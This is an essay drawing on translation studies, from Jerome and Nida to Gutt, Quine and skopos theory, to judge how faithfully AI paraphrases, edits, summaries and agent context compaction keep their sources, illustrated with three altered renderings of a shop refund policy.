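# Judging faithful AI paraphrase and summarization: what translation studies' debates on fidelity offer

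## Why compare an AI summary with a translation?

In translation, fidelity is the degree to which the translated text keeps what it should of the original. Translators have argued for some two thousand years about what that includes: the words, the meaning, the style, perhaps the effect on a reader. Translation studies, the academic field that inherited those arguments, deals mostly with texts that pass from one language into another. But the same question arises whenever someone rewrites a text for someone else in the same language. Large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text that write in reply to instructions) now do a great deal of that rewriting. In this report, the source is the text that a person or model translates, paraphrases, edits or summarizes, and the rendering is the result.

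*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts that people typed into M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for office work, during one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text, while summarizing, planning and meeting-related requests together made up about 7%. That figure probably understates how often people read AI summaries, since the sample leaves out anything done inside the applications themselves, such as having Outlook summarize an email thread. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), as quoted in National Review, reports that about two-thirds of all writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to modify text the user supplies. Its examples of modifying text include editing, critiquing and translating, so it counts translation and editing in the same category.

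### Rewording as a kind of translation

The usual authority for putting them together is the linguist Roman Jakobson, in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959). He held that the meaning of any word is its translation into some further sign. To explain "bachelor", for instance, a speaker offers "unmarried man". On this view translation goes on all the time, and Jakobson sorted it into three kinds:

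- Intralingual translation, or rewording, interprets words by means of other words of the same language.
- Interlingual translation, which he also called "translation proper", interprets them by means of another language.
- Intersemiotic translation, or transmutation, interprets them by means of signs that are not words, as when a story becomes a dance or a painting.

An AI paraphrase of an English memo in English is a case of rewording. The classification is useful because exact equivalents are rare in both rewording and translation proper. In Jakobson's example of rewording, every celibate is a bachelor, but not every bachelor is a celibate. Between languages, the English word "cheese" includes cottage cheese, but the standard Russian word for cheese does not. In both cases, the writer may have to use a phrase because no single word matches.

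Translation also differs from paraphrase within one language, because grammar can force a translator to add information. To put "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator must decide whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed, because Russian grammar marks both and the English sentence specifies neither. Someone rewording English in English never has to add information in this way, because the original words are always available. No rule of grammar can excuse a change of meaning, so in principle a paraphrase, including one by an AI, is easier to hold to account than a translation.

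Not every translation scholar accepts that rewording within one language counts as translation. Mossop (2016), in *‘Intralingual translation’*, argues that writing a plain-language version of a medical document, for example, is too unlike work between languages to be called "translation". In his view, people who write such versions mainly want to explain the text or make it more readable, whereas translators spend most of their time "equivalencing", or producing a wording that they think means more or less the same as the passage in front of them. He does count updating old literature and rewording dialect as translation, because he regards these as work between two languages. Scholars on the other side reply that translators between languages also omit, add and restructure, only less, so the difference is one of degree. The profession has not settled the matter either. *Intralingual translation*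 (2026), a chapter, reports on focus groups and interviews in which translators, project managers and chief executives at two translation agencies were asked whether rewording belongs to their field. The discussion covered training, payment and creativity as well as language.

Mossop withholds the name when the writer was not trying to keep the meaning the same, and that test matters more here than the name itself. Elsewhere Mossop says explicitly that most translators are set apart by a mental stance, an orientation toward sameness of meaning, from which they depart in a few passages so that readers will accept the result. This criterion is workable for people, who can report what they were trying to do. It is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can simply infer its stance (if it has one) from the text. An auditor can, however, look at the request. "Correct the grammar" plainly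 requires the same meaning, while "explain this to a patient" requires it only in part.

### Word for word or sense for sense

Long before anyone classified translations, people quarrelled over how closely they should follow the wording of the source. One of the best-known statements comes from a man defending himself against a charge of falsification. Jerome, in *To Pammachius on the Best Method of Translating*, a letter of AD 395, tells how it came about. Eusebius of Cremona, who lived in his monastery and knew no Greek, wanted to read a much-admired letter from one bishop, Epiphanius, to another, John of Jerusalem. He asked Jerome to put it into Latin and to simplify the argument while he was at it. Jerome dictated a version quickly and asked Eusebius to keep it private. Eighteen months later a copy got out, and hostile readers went through it. They complained that he had not translated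 word for word. He had written "dear friend" where the Greek had "honourable sir". Worse, he had left out the words "most reverend pope". (The title "pope" had at first belonged to every bishop. By then it was narrowing to the most senior ones, though Jerome himself still used it in the wider sense.)

Jerome openly said that he translated sense for sense, not word for word, except in holy scripture, "where even the order of the words is a mystery". He cited Cicero, who had translated two famous Greek speeches into Latin and believed that he owed the reader "an equivalent in value" rather than the words one by one. He also argued that literal translation damages style, since putting Homer into Latin word for word would make "the most eloquent of poets scarcely articulate". He insisted that in translating the letter he had not changed the sense, added anything, or slipped in any doctrine of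 his own.

This is a good defence against the complaint about "dear friend", but a weaker one against the complaint about the missing title. A form of address carries no doctrine, but respect is part of what a letter between bishops conveys, and since Jerome was known to be bitter toward John, a reader could easily take the omission for a slight. The rule "translate the sense" does not settle whether a courtesy is part of the sense. Twentieth-century theories of equivalence, the relation of equal value between source and rendering, are largely attempts to answer that kind of question. Jakobson closed his essay on the same difficulty, responding to the Italian pun that makes every translator a traitor by asking "translator of what messages? betrayer of what values?"

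The purpose of a translation or summary also matters. Jerome's friend had asked for a simplified version for his own use, but Jerome's critics judged it as if it were a public record. A similar misunderstanding can arise when someone asks a chatbot for the gist of a contract and then forwards the answer to a colleague as "what the contract says."

### What each kind of rewriting may change

Surveys of AI use tend to group different kinds of rewriting together. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian study, defined "assisted writing" to include correcting grammar, paraphrasing and summarizing. This is reasonable for counting users but less useful for judging the text they get back, because each task permits different changes.

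A paraphrase has to change the wording. Otherwise it is a copy, as *Roman Jakobson* (2022), a blog post on translation theory, points out. But it must keep the content, including how firmly the source states each claim.

By default, an edit may change only what the request names, which could be a single comma or the tone of a whole letter. An editor who is asked to fix the spelling and also improves an argument has gone beyond the instructions. An editor should keep any original wording that the request doesn't cover, whereas someone writing a paraphrase is free to replace it.

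A summary must be shorter than its source, so it must lose content. It may also merge points from different parts of the source or replace particulars with a general term, but it must not add anything the source doesn't support. Summarization researchers call this last requirement faithfulness. It is narrower than fidelity, because a summary can meet it and still leave out something its reader needs.

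Context compaction, the newest of these, is used with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs or sending messages. An agent's history of instructions, results and decisions grows with each step, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Before the history reaches that limit, the software replaces it with a shorter version, usually a summary, and the agent continues from there. Compaction may drop whatever the rest of the task will not need, but it should keep any side constraint, meaning a standing instruction that limits how the agent may do the task without changing the goal ("ask me before you delete anything"). Readers of an ordinary summary can check it against the source, but after compaction the agent usually has to rely on the shorter version alone, as Eusebius had to rely on a translation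 because he could not read the Greek.

### Where the comparison is weak

The obvious objection to this comparison is that people ask for a summary because they want something left out, and hardly anyone asks that of a translator. Grading instructions show how much the two tasks differ. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) grades the fidelity of translations on a seven-point scale and reserves the top mark for those with "no errors or omissions whatsoever". *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) tells its graders that a summary sentence is still factually consistent even if it omits "one, some or all" of the specific details. A text that omits details could therefore get full marks for faithfulness under the second rule and fail badly under the first.

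So we cannot simply apply a translation standard to summaries, but the gap is somewhat narrower than the two rules imply. Film subtitlers both translate and summarize, because each line has to fit the screen and viewers have only a few seconds to read it. Mossop suggests that one could argue subtitlers still aim at the same meaning, within those physical limits. Someone writing a summary to a set length might have the same aim. Judging that kind of summary requires assessing omissions separately from distortions, and the usual vocabulary for doing so has two parts.

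The first is entailment. One statement entails another when the second must be true if the first is. As Jakobson uses the words, "he is a celibate" entails "he is a bachelor", but not the reverse, while "he is a bachelor" and "he is an unmarried man" entail each other. A summary loses information, so one can ask only that the source entail the summary. It seems fair to ask that a paraphrase and its source entail each other. The summarization guideline is looser than strict entailment in at least one respect, since it also lets a summary replace a broad term with a more specific one, provided the original information survives.

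The second is coverage, the share of the source's relevant content that a rendering keeps. Neither measure is much use alone, because a blank page contains no unsupported statements and a photocopy covers everything but saves the reader no time. Relevance is hard to judge because it depends on who will read the rendering and why, which can't be determined by comparing the two texts alone.

Checking either property by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades text. According to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025), this practice is ubiquitous, and most studies comparing methods found that it performed best. The review also cites a study in which several LLM judges showed minimal correlation with human graders on summaries. These results concern older models, but they are still a reason to check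 a judge's scores before relying on them.

### A refund policy and three renderings

A very small source is enough to make these distinctions concrete. Suppose a shop gives the following instructions to its staff, or to an AI agent that handles refunds:

> Staff may refund up to $200 without approval. Larger refunds probably need a manager's sign-off. Never refund to a different card. These rules end on 31 March.

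Its 27 words contain a permission with a limit, a requirement the writer was unsure of, a flat prohibition and an expiry date. Suppose three different rewrites come back.

**Rendering A:**

> Staff may refund up to $200 without approval. Larger refunds must have a manager's sign-off. Never refund to a different card. These rules end on 31 March.

Rendering A keeps all four sentences but changes "probably need" to "must have", which turns a likely requirement into a definite one.

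**Rendering B:**

> Staff may refund up to $200 without approval.

Rendering B repeats the first sentence exactly but omits the other three, which contain the sign-off for larger refunds, the ban on using a different card and the date the rules end.

**Rendering C:**

> Staff may refund up to $200 without approval. Larger refunds probably need a manager's sign-off to prevent fraud. Staff must never refund to a different card. These rules end on 31 March.

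Rendering C keeps every word of the source, including "probably", but adds "to prevent fraud", a reason for the sign-off that the source doesn't give.

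## What can it mean for two texts to say the same thing?

Most readers could point to what each of the three renderings of the refund policy gets wrong, but it is harder to name the standard they fail to meet. The obvious standard is "the same meaning," which could mean the same facts or the same result when a clerk acts on the text. A rendering can match its source in one of these respects and not the other. Translation scholars have argued about this since the 1950s under the name of equivalence. Rabadán Álvarez (2022) writes in *Equivalence* that some scholars think equivalence is what makes a text a translation, some find it a useful tool for describing translations, and some regard it as an obstacle. She holds that every method of assessing translation quality uses equivalence as its yardstick, and an auditor would use it the same way.

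### Matching the text or matching its effect

Eugene Nida was an American linguist who organized Bible translation and trained field translators, often for languages and cultures very far from those of the Bible. In *Principles of Correspondence*, Nida (1964) started from the premise that no two languages match in their meanings or sentence patterns, so no translation can be exact. He quoted an older remark that a translator takes on a debt and must pay it "not with the same money, but the same sum". He then described two ways of deciding what a translation must keep the same.

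In formal equivalence, the translator matches both the form and the content of the message, rendering poetry as poetry, sentence as sentence and concept as concept. A strict translator translates nouns as nouns, keeps every sentence whole and uses one fixed word for each key term. The result usually needs footnotes, but it lets readers see how the original works. Someone reading Plato in English, for example, may want a key term translated by the same word every time, to follow how Plato builds a system on it.

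In dynamic equivalence, the translator follows the principle of equivalent effect, trying to give new readers substantially the same relationship to the message as the original readers had. Nida's best-known example is the instruction in Romans to "greet one another with a holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and explains in a note that people greeted each other this way in New Testament times. J. B. Phillips, whose version Nida admired, instead wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around". Nida still required a dynamic translation, which he defined as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message", to reflect the meaning and intent of the source. He gave meaning priority over style when the two conflicted.

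Rendering A of the refund policy does very well on a formal comparison because it replaces only two of the source's 27 words, while C adds five and B drops 19. Nida's formal equivalence covers content as well as form, so a careful checker would notice that "probably need" has become "must have". But the checker would have no formal reason to treat this small mismatch as worse than any other. A formal comparison is better at catching an easily missed change in C, where the source's bare command, "Never refund to a different card", becomes "Staff must never refund to a different card". If the reader is an AI agent that handles refunds, the original command applies to it directly, but the new sentence may not.

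Equivalent effect gives different results. A clerk handling a $350 return will most likely look for a manager whether the text says "probably need" or "must have", so A passes if one is available. If no manager is in the building, a clerk working from the source might go ahead, but one working from A would refuse. B changes what happens when a customer asks for the money on a different card. C may change nothing, unless a clerk who trusts the customer decides that a fraud check is pointless.

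Nida also described translators with an "imperative" purpose, who want the text to be so clear that nobody can misunderstand it. An editor with that purpose could easily produce rendering A, since "must" is clearer than "probably". Nida's rule about meaning and intent would count against the change, but only if the editor recognized the writer's doubt as part of the meaning.

Equivalent effect drew heavy criticism, much of which Munday (2016) collects in *Introducing Translation Studies*. The translation scholars van den Broeck and Larose thought it impossible, questioning how anyone would measure the effect and on whom, and how a text could get the same response in two cultures and two periods. Peter Newmark, who wrote widely used textbooks for translators, called its success "illusory" and gave the example of Homer, whose modern readers in English cannot respond as ancient Greeks did to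 a performance. Qian Hu argued that effect depends on form, which the translator cannot carry over. The closest Chinese words for "animal", "vegetable", "mineral" and "monster" all contain the same character, meaning "object", so a translator who picks the natural equivalent each time creates a repetition absent from the English. Edwin Gentzler objected to the aim itself, which he took to be converting readers to Protestant Christianity, while some religious groups complained that nobody may alter the word of God. Nida conceded that a translator is not always sure how the original audience responded, or was supposed to respond.

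Several of these objections depend on distance between readers, which may be very small within one language. A memo and its paraphrase can have the same readers, in the same office, in the same week. A manager could give the source to half the staff and the rendering to the other half, then compare what they do, which makes equivalent effect a more promising test for instructions than for scripture. It still matters whose reactions are compared, because a new clerk and an experienced one may react differently to "probably". A would also pass any such test if nobody happened to behave differently, even though it states a rule that the shop never made.

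### Five frames and a ranking

Werner Koller, a Swiss scholar whose 1979 textbook became a standard work in German, thought that calling a translation "equivalent" to its source was empty until one added in what respect. He distinguished five frames, which the translation theorist Anthony Pym lists in a review of the book. The refund policy gives each of them something to apply to:

- Denotative equivalence concerns the things and facts outside the text, here the amounts, the cards, the date and whether larger refunds need a sign-off.
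- Connotative equivalence concerns how the source puts things, including its level of formality. "Sign-off" is more casual than "authorization".
- Text-normative equivalence concerns the conventions for texts of that kind, here how staff policies normally read.
- Pragmatic equivalence concerns the people who will read the rendering and what they need in order to understand it.
- Formal equivalence concerns the shape and aesthetic qualities of the source. The refund policy has four short sentences with one rule or fact in each. (Nida's term is the same, but his covers content too.)

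Translators can seldom satisfy all five frames at once, so Koller required them to analyse each text and then rank the frames for it. Two auditors who rank the frames differently could therefore apply his scheme correctly and reach opposite verdicts on the same rendering. Policies rarely contain the word "probably", so an editor who puts text norms first could treat it as a drafting fault and change it to "must", producing rendering A, while an editor who puts denotation first could not justify that change. An editor who cares most about the reader might defend C, arguing that people follow a rule more willingly when they know the reason for it.

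Pym (1997), in *Koller's Äquivalenz*, makes much the same complaint. Koller wrote very little about how to arrive at the correct ranking, and the text analysis he recommended seems to involve examining everything one could. Pym also finds no firm theoretical reason for having exactly five frames. Koller's 1979 discussion of equivalence as a concept took six pages and had no examples. By 1992 he had expanded his treatment of equivalence to about 140 pages, with many examples, but he kept the five frames. Pym suggests that the purpose of the translation could supply the ranking, although the theorists who made purpose central mostly presented themselves as Koller's opponents.

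Gerzymisch-Arbogast (2001), in *Equivalence Parameters and Evaluation*, makes the more modest proposal that anyone who judges a translation should state which criteria they chose for that text and how they ranked them. She thinks this is as much objectivity as we can expect. People who disagree can then discuss the criteria instead of trading opinions about a single word. An auditor of AI rewriting could adopt this almost unchanged, ideally writing down the ranking before seeing the rendering, because it is easy to excuse a text one already likes by choosing a ranking that suits it.

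Gerzymisch-Arbogast also diagrams a text as a network of simple relations between things. Some parts do not connect, so readers have to bridge the gaps with their own hypotheses. She draws these bridges as dotted lines to show that the information comes from the reader. "To prevent fraud" is a hypothesis a sensible reader would supply, but rendering C includes it as if the shop had written it.

### Equivalents that translators find and equivalents they make

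Koller's frames describe the ways in which two texts can match. Pym, in *Natural and directional equivalence in theories of translation*, argues that theorists had been talking about two kinds of equivalence, which differ in where the match comes from. Natural equivalents already exist and the translator only has to find them, while directional equivalents are created when a translator decides to use one expression for another.

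Mossop, in *Review of Anthony Pym, Exploring Translation Theories*, gives an example of each. To translate the road sign "slow" into French, a translator asks what French signs use to make drivers slow down and finds the verb "ralentir". The pair works equally well in the other direction. A translator might also put "Eton" into German as "englische Eliteschule" ("English elite school"). That may be a good choice for readers who have never heard of Eton, but hardly anyone translating the German phrase into English would come up with "Eton".

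Pym suspects that natural equivalence is partly an illusion. Committees often decide which technical terms match in two languages, and even "Friday" and the Spanish "viernes" correspond only because the seven-day week spread from the Middle East. Mossop thinks this goes too far, since it is not obvious what similar history could explain the match between "water" and "agua".

Both natural and directional equivalence occur within a single language. "31 March" and "the last day of March" are natural equivalents, since a writer can replace either with the other without loss. "A senior colleague's approval" is at best a directional equivalent of "a manager's sign-off", because a reader couldn't confidently infer "manager" from "senior colleague". Summaries are directional almost by definition. "The shop limits refunds until the end of March" might serve as a one-line summary of the whole policy,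 but no one could reconstruct the policy from it.

This corresponds roughly to entailment. Natural equivalents entail each other, while a school that is Eton must be an English elite school, but an English elite school need not be Eton. But a translator may also create an equivalent that the source does not entail, as Phillips did with his handshake.

An auditor can use this distinction to decide which comparisons a simple check can handle. Amounts, dates and defined terms have natural equivalents, so the auditor can look them up, and a mismatch is a mistake. With directional choices, two competent writers will summarize the same page in different words, so the difference is not evidence against either summary. A rendering also doesn't fail merely because translating it back produces different wording from the original.

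### The charge of false symmetry

Mary Snell-Hornby made the best-known attack on equivalence in 1988, arguing that the term was ill-defined and "presents an illusion of symmetry between languages". Languages divide up the world differently, as Jakobson's example of cheese shows, and she thought a theory built on equal values would hide the problems translators face.

Pym (1995), in *European Translation Studies, une science qui dérange*, answered that Snell-Hornby had attacked a view nobody held. She cited no one who believed that languages were symmetrical. Koller had said that he was concerned with language as people use it in particular texts, and left comparisons between whole languages to other linguists. Nida's dynamic equivalence presupposes that languages are asymmetrical. Snell-Hornby also claimed elsewhere to have counted 58 types of equivalence in German writing on translation,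 and Pym asked how she could be sure that such an ambiguous word presented this one illusion. Gerzymisch-Arbogast also attributes the dispute to a confusion of levels. "Equivalence" can be a neutral name for any relation between a source and its translation, or a favourable judgement of a particular pair, and neither use implies that languages are symmetrical.

Pym seems to have the stronger argument. The charge is even weaker against rewriting within one language, where the original and the rewrite draw on the same vocabulary and grammar.

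Pym went on to argue that even if equivalence is an illusion, translation needs that illusion to work. People pay for a translation because they believe it is equal to the original on whatever level matters to them. No one has to compare the two passage by passage. In Mossop's summary of this view, professional translators only have to avoid writing anything that would make readers doubt the match.

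This plausibly describes how people treat translations, and it also fits the person who forwards a chatbot's gist as "what the contract says". But it is inadequate as a standard for auditing. Rendering A reads exactly as a policy should, so a clerk would have no reason to doubt it and would believe it as fully as Pym describes, even though it is wrong about the sign-off.

### Counting shared implications

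Ernst-August Gutt thought that translation needed no theory of its own. His *A theoretical account of translation* relies instead on relevance theory, a general account of communication that Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson published in 1986. They held that a speaker's words convey only part of what he means, and that the listener infers the rest by combining them with what he already knows. The listener tries the assumptions that come to mind most easily and settles on the first interpretation that is worth the effort. Gutt gives the example "There is a police car over there." If the speaker's car has broken down, the remark can mean "Let's go and ask for help." If the car has only one working headlight, it can mean "Let's turn off before they see us."

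The theory divides what a speaker communicates into explicatures and implicatures. Explicatures are what the speaker states outright, once the listener has worked out who or what the words refer to. Implicatures are further conclusions that the speaker intends the listener to reach with the help of the context. Two texts have interpretive resemblance to the extent that they share explicatures and implicatures.

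To apply this to the refund policy, we need a context. Suppose a clerk is reading the policy in March. She has two returns to process, one for $150 on the original card and one for $350. She knows that some customers have lost the card they paid with, and that the shop will still be giving refunds in April. One reasonable list of implications has eight items, four explicatures followed by four implicatures.

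| Implication of the source | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff may refund up to $200 without approval. | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Larger refunds probably need a manager's sign-off. | no | no | yes |
| 3. Staff may never refund to a different card. | yes | no | yes |
| 4. These rules end on 31 March. | yes | no | yes |
| 5. The clerk can pay the $150 now. | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. She should find out whether the $350 needs a sign-off. | no | no | yes |
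| 7. A customer who has lost the original card cannot have the money on a new one. | yes | no | yes |
| 8. Staff should look for new rules in April. | yes | no | yes |
| **Shared with the source** | **6 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight, because someone else could split or merge the items and get different totals. They also depend on the reader. For a clerk who only handles February returns of $20 to the original card, B contains everything she will use.

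A more serious defect in the table is that C gets full marks, because adding a reason for the sign-off doesn't reduce what C shares with the source. An auditor would therefore also need to count the implications that the rendering has and the source lacks. C has at least one, that the sign-off exists to prevent fraud, and A has the definite requirement.

B can mislead by deletion alone, even though the source entails every word of it. A clerk who reads only "Staff may refund up to $200 without approval" may conclude that anything above $200 does need approval. The next sentence in the source softens that to "probably", but B omits it, so readers infer the same firm rule they would get from A, although B never states it. The clerk may also suppose that any card will do. B still passes the usual test of faithfulness, because that test checks only entailment. Gutt's account also covers misleading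 omissions.

### Direct translation, indirect translation and summaries

Gutt distinguishes two kinds of translation by how much resemblance the translator promises. In a direct translation, the translator promises complete resemblance to the original, provided that readers interpret the translation in the context the original author had in mind. In an indirect translation, the translator promises only adequate resemblance, in the respects that matter to its readers. Mossop illustrates the difference with the sentence "The back door is open", written for people who know that thieves are around. A direct translation keeps the sentence, and new readers have to find out about the thieves themselves. An indirect translation might be "We should close the back door."

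Direct translation leaves readers to supply the original context themselves. Gutt gives an example from Mark's Gospel, in which four men get a paralysed friend to Jesus by lowering him through a roof. A man helping with one translation knew only steep thatched roofs and assumed that the men had got up there by a miracle. An indirect translation could mention the stairs, but a direct translation may not, because readers who already knew the original context would take the extra detail as part of the message. For the same reason, Gutt says, direct translation rules out summarizing.

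Complete resemblance also includes effects that depend on sentence structure. *A Tale of Two Cities* opens with "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times" and continues in matched pairs. One Russian translation merged the paired statements, giving roughly "It was the best and worst of times". The critic Kornei Chukovskii felt that the irony was gone and blamed the lost rhythm. Gutt attributes the irony to the separate statements, each of which can echo what some group of people believed, letting Dickens make fun of them all. The merged version has only one speaker, who is being paradoxical. Joining short sentences is a common way to tighten prose, so an edit could lose this kind of irony while keeping every fact.

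Because resemblance is a matter of degree, the same account covers summaries. Gutt imagines a stranger stopping him in the street and describing his money troubles in vivid detail. A friend asks afterwards what it was about, and Gutt says, "Oh, he wanted some money." The stranger may only have implied this. The summary then shares just that one implicature with the whole conversation, but it is still a good summary. A checker who searched the transcript for a sentence stating the request would find none, and might wrongly mark the summary as unsupported.

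Summaries and translations can both obscure whether a speaker is putting forward a statement as true, which Gutt calls descriptive use, or reporting what someone else thinks, which he calls interpretive use. The wording is often identical. A book reviewer, for example, may set out an author's ideas in plain sentences and then reject them all. Listeners sometimes mistake a report for the speaker's own view. Philipp Jenninger, then president of the West German parliament, outlined Nazi thinking in a speech without always marking it as quotation. Some people took the views to be his own, and he had to resign, though not only for that reason. An AI summary that shortens "the company claims the product is safe" to "the product is safe" can mislead readers in the same way.

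In interpretive use, we check a text against its source. Carl points out in *Representation and Resemblance in Translation* that someone translating "It is raining in Rome" does not need to know whether it is raining there. Likewise, an accurate summary of a mistaken document will repeat the mistake, and someone judging its fidelity should not mark it down for that.

### How much resemblance is enough?

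This definition is broad enough to include nearly everything. If one shared implication is enough for some resemblance, then "This shop gives refunds" resembles the refund policy. Carl quotes Sperber and Wilson's own remark that "anything may resemble anything in at least some respect". He says that a snail resembles a tree in that both live in the forest, but a translator can't usually translate "tree" as "snail".

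Gutt admits that the scale of resemblance has a well-defined upper limit, complete resemblance, but no principled cut-off at the lower end. He argues that dividing this continuum into types would be arbitrary. It would also be unnecessary, because whoever presents an indirect translation leads the audience to presume that it resembles the original closely enough in the respects relevant to them. The translation succeeds or fails depending on whether that is true. His test case is a novel in which the sky is "the grey of Guiseley sandstone". A German translator can write just "sandstone" for readers with purely literary interests, but should keep the place name for readers who also want to learn about the region.

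Gutt's account is a persuasive explanation of why some translations work and others mislead, and he says explanation is all he intends. It shows an auditor what to settle first, namely who the readers are and what they already know, but it doesn't set a threshold for passing. It also implies that judging a rendering includes judging its label. Someone who presents B as "the refund policy" creates an expectation that B can't meet, whereas the same sentence under the heading "How much you can refund without asking" would do fairly well. Gutt similarly advises translators to tell their audience what they were trying to achieve.

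### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there is always a fact about what the source means, which everyone so far has assumed. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever studied. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, the attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life are in view too, so pointing can't show which of these the word means. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which local expression means "the same". If the linguist translates that expression differently, in a suitable way, an odd translation of "gavagai" will fit the answers too.

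Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could each fit everything speakers were disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence in ways nobody would accept as equivalent. He held that more evidence could not settle which manual was right, because once a manual fits all those dispositions, there is nothing further for it to be right or wrong about. He thought the same was true within our own language. We normally take a neighbour's "rabbit" to mean what ours does, but other schemes would fit the neighbour's behaviour equally well.

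For an auditor, this would mean that "the paraphrase has the same meaning as the source" does not report a hidden fact beyond how people use and respond to the two texts. But a translation manual still has to fit what speakers accept and reject, and that is enough to reveal the faults in the refund renderings. Someone who has read the source will say that a $350 refund does "not definitely" need a sign-off, while a reader of A will say that it does. A reader of B has nothing to go on when asked about a different card. Quine's problem arises only among renderings that pass every test of this sort, and an auditor is unlikely to reach that point before finding ordinary errors. If anything, his view favours testing what readers would accept after reading each text over searching for a meaning behind the words.

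Noam Chomsky argued that more than one theory can always fit the data in any empirical science, so Quine had given no reason to single out meaning. Quine answered that translation differs from physics because there is no fact for rival translations to be right or wrong about, which left the disagreement largely unresolved. Gareth Evans attacked the rabbit example itself. He argued that a theory of a language has to explain how speakers combine words, and that these combinations help rule out some translations. If "gavagai" meant a part of a rabbit, we would expect speakers to say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with a white foot. If they refuse, "rabbit" is the better translation. John Searle replied that each of us knows whether we mean rabbits or rabbit parts, so a theory that implies there is no difference must be mistaken.

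Mossop imagines most practising translators agreeing that some uncertainty is unresolvable, "but so what?" Communication is a practical activity and does not need a perfect transfer of meaning between minds. This doesn't refute Quine, who never denied that people translate successfully, but it suggests spending effort on the uncertainty that can be resolved. In Mossop's experience, unclear passages mostly come from bad writing or an unfamiliar subject, and the translator can often resolve them by doing some research or asking the author.

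### Keeping the source's ambiguities

The refund policy has several unclear passages of this everyday kind. "Larger refunds probably need a manager's sign-off" could mean that the writer isn't sure of the rule, or that most but not all larger refunds need a sign-off. The $200 limit could apply to each refund or to each customer. "These rules" may also include the ban on using a different card, in which case "never" lasts only until 31 March.

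Under the principle of exegetical neutrality, if a passage raises legitimate questions of interpretation for a native reader, the translator should if at all possible leave readers of the translation facing the same questions. The translator should therefore avoid wording that fits only one answer. Peter Long and Roger White, who translated the posthumous papers of the German logician Gottlob Frege, stated the principle in 1980 while defending their translation of "Bedeutung", one of his most disputed terms.

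Grammar may make this impossible between languages, as with the hired worker in Russian, but someone rewording a text in the same language can usually keep the ambiguous word. Rendering A removes the ambiguity of "probably" by stating a rule that fits neither reading. Rendering C keeps "probably" but adds a reason for the sign-off, which the source left open.

Neutrality can make a text less useful. Nida's translator with an imperative purpose wants to leave no room for misunderstanding, and a clerk with a customer waiting would much prefer a plain answer to a preserved ambiguity. The principle also covers only legitimate questions, and a clumsy sentence may raise questions its writer never intended. A summary may not have room for the ambiguous sentence at all. Mossop says that translators who can't resolve a doubt fudge, guess or write a note to the client. Of these, only the note gives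 readers a clear text and also tells them that somebody other than the author made the choice.

To test for neutrality, an auditor could list the questions that a careful reader of the source would still have, then check whether the rendering resolves any of them. For the refund policy, the first would be the question left open by the word "probably". A paraphrase that resolved it without a note would fail, even if the shop's owner later confirmed the guess.

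## Does faithfulness depend on what the text is for?

Pym suggested ranking Koller's frames by purpose, which had been central to several German theories of translation since the 1970s. The scholars behind those theories disagreed with Koller about how much the source should still constrain a translation once its purpose has been stated. Anyone who judges an AI summary has to decide the same question.

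### Three types of text

In 1971, Katharina Reiss proposed a systematic way to assess translations, starting from the type of text. Munday sets out her scheme. An informative text, such as an encyclopedia entry, mainly conveys facts, so its translator should carry over all the content in plain prose and spell things out where readers need it. In an expressive text, such as a poem, the form matters most, and the translator tries to write from the author's standpoint. An operative text, such as an advertisement, is meant to make its readers do something, so its translator may change words and images to get the same response. Preserving a metaphor therefore matters more in a novel than in a report, where conveying its plain meaning is enough.

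Reiss judged a translation mainly by whether it performs the main function of its source. But the refund policy is meant both to inform staff of the rules and to make them comply. Munday raises the same difficulty with a company's annual report, which is meant to inform the directors but also to persuade shareholders that the company is in good hands. Even "plain prose" is doubtful advice for some informative texts. English financial writing is full of metaphors, so a translator might reasonably turn "profits soar" into "profits increase considerably" for readers used to a drier style. A translator working into English may have to add metaphors.

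The scheme works best when the source and the translation have the same function, and Reiss knew that sometimes they don't. Swift wrote *Gulliver's Travels* to attack the government of his day, but most readers and translators now treat it as entertainment. A candidate gives an election speech to win votes, but a translation for foreign analysts should tell them what the candidate proposed. Many AI summaries also change the function. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a sales brochure usually wants to know what the company is offering, so a summary as persuasive as the brochure would be a bad one.

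### Purpose before fidelity

Hans Vermeer offered a general theory that covers these cases. According to *A tale of two Skopos theories*, he based his 1978 article on a lecture at the University of Mainz and published it in a journal aimed mainly at practising translators and interpreters. He called the purpose of a translation its skopos, from the Greek for "aim". Schäffner, in *Skopos theory*, gives his three rules, in order of priority:

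1. The skopos rule: the purpose of the translation determines how the translator works.
2. The coherence rule: the intended readers must be able to make sense of the translation, given what they know and the situation they are in.
3. The fidelity rule: some relationship between the translation and the source must remain, once the translation satisfies the first two rules.

The third rule requires very little, because it doesn't specify how the translation must relate to its source. In their 1984 book, Reiss and Vermeer described a text as an "offer of information", from which the translator passes on the parts that suit the new readers. So no source has a single correct translation, and nobody can translate a text properly until someone has specified the translation's purpose. Schäffner warns against reading this as a general licence for free translation, because fidelity to the source can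 itself be the purpose, as when a court needs to know exactly what a contract says.

Translators learn the purpose from a brief, which states what the translation is for, who will read it and what it must keep. The German translation scholar Christiane Nord (2006), in *Translating as a Purposeful Activity*, describes two main ways of responding to a brief. A documentary translation tells its readers about the source text and how it works for its original readers. Her example is a Brazilian school report translated into German for a student applying for a scholarship at a German university. It remains a Brazilian report, and the translator adds an annex on the Brazilian marking system. An instrumental translation serves its own purpose for new readers, such as a German washing-machine manual translated from Korean for people who have no interest in the original.

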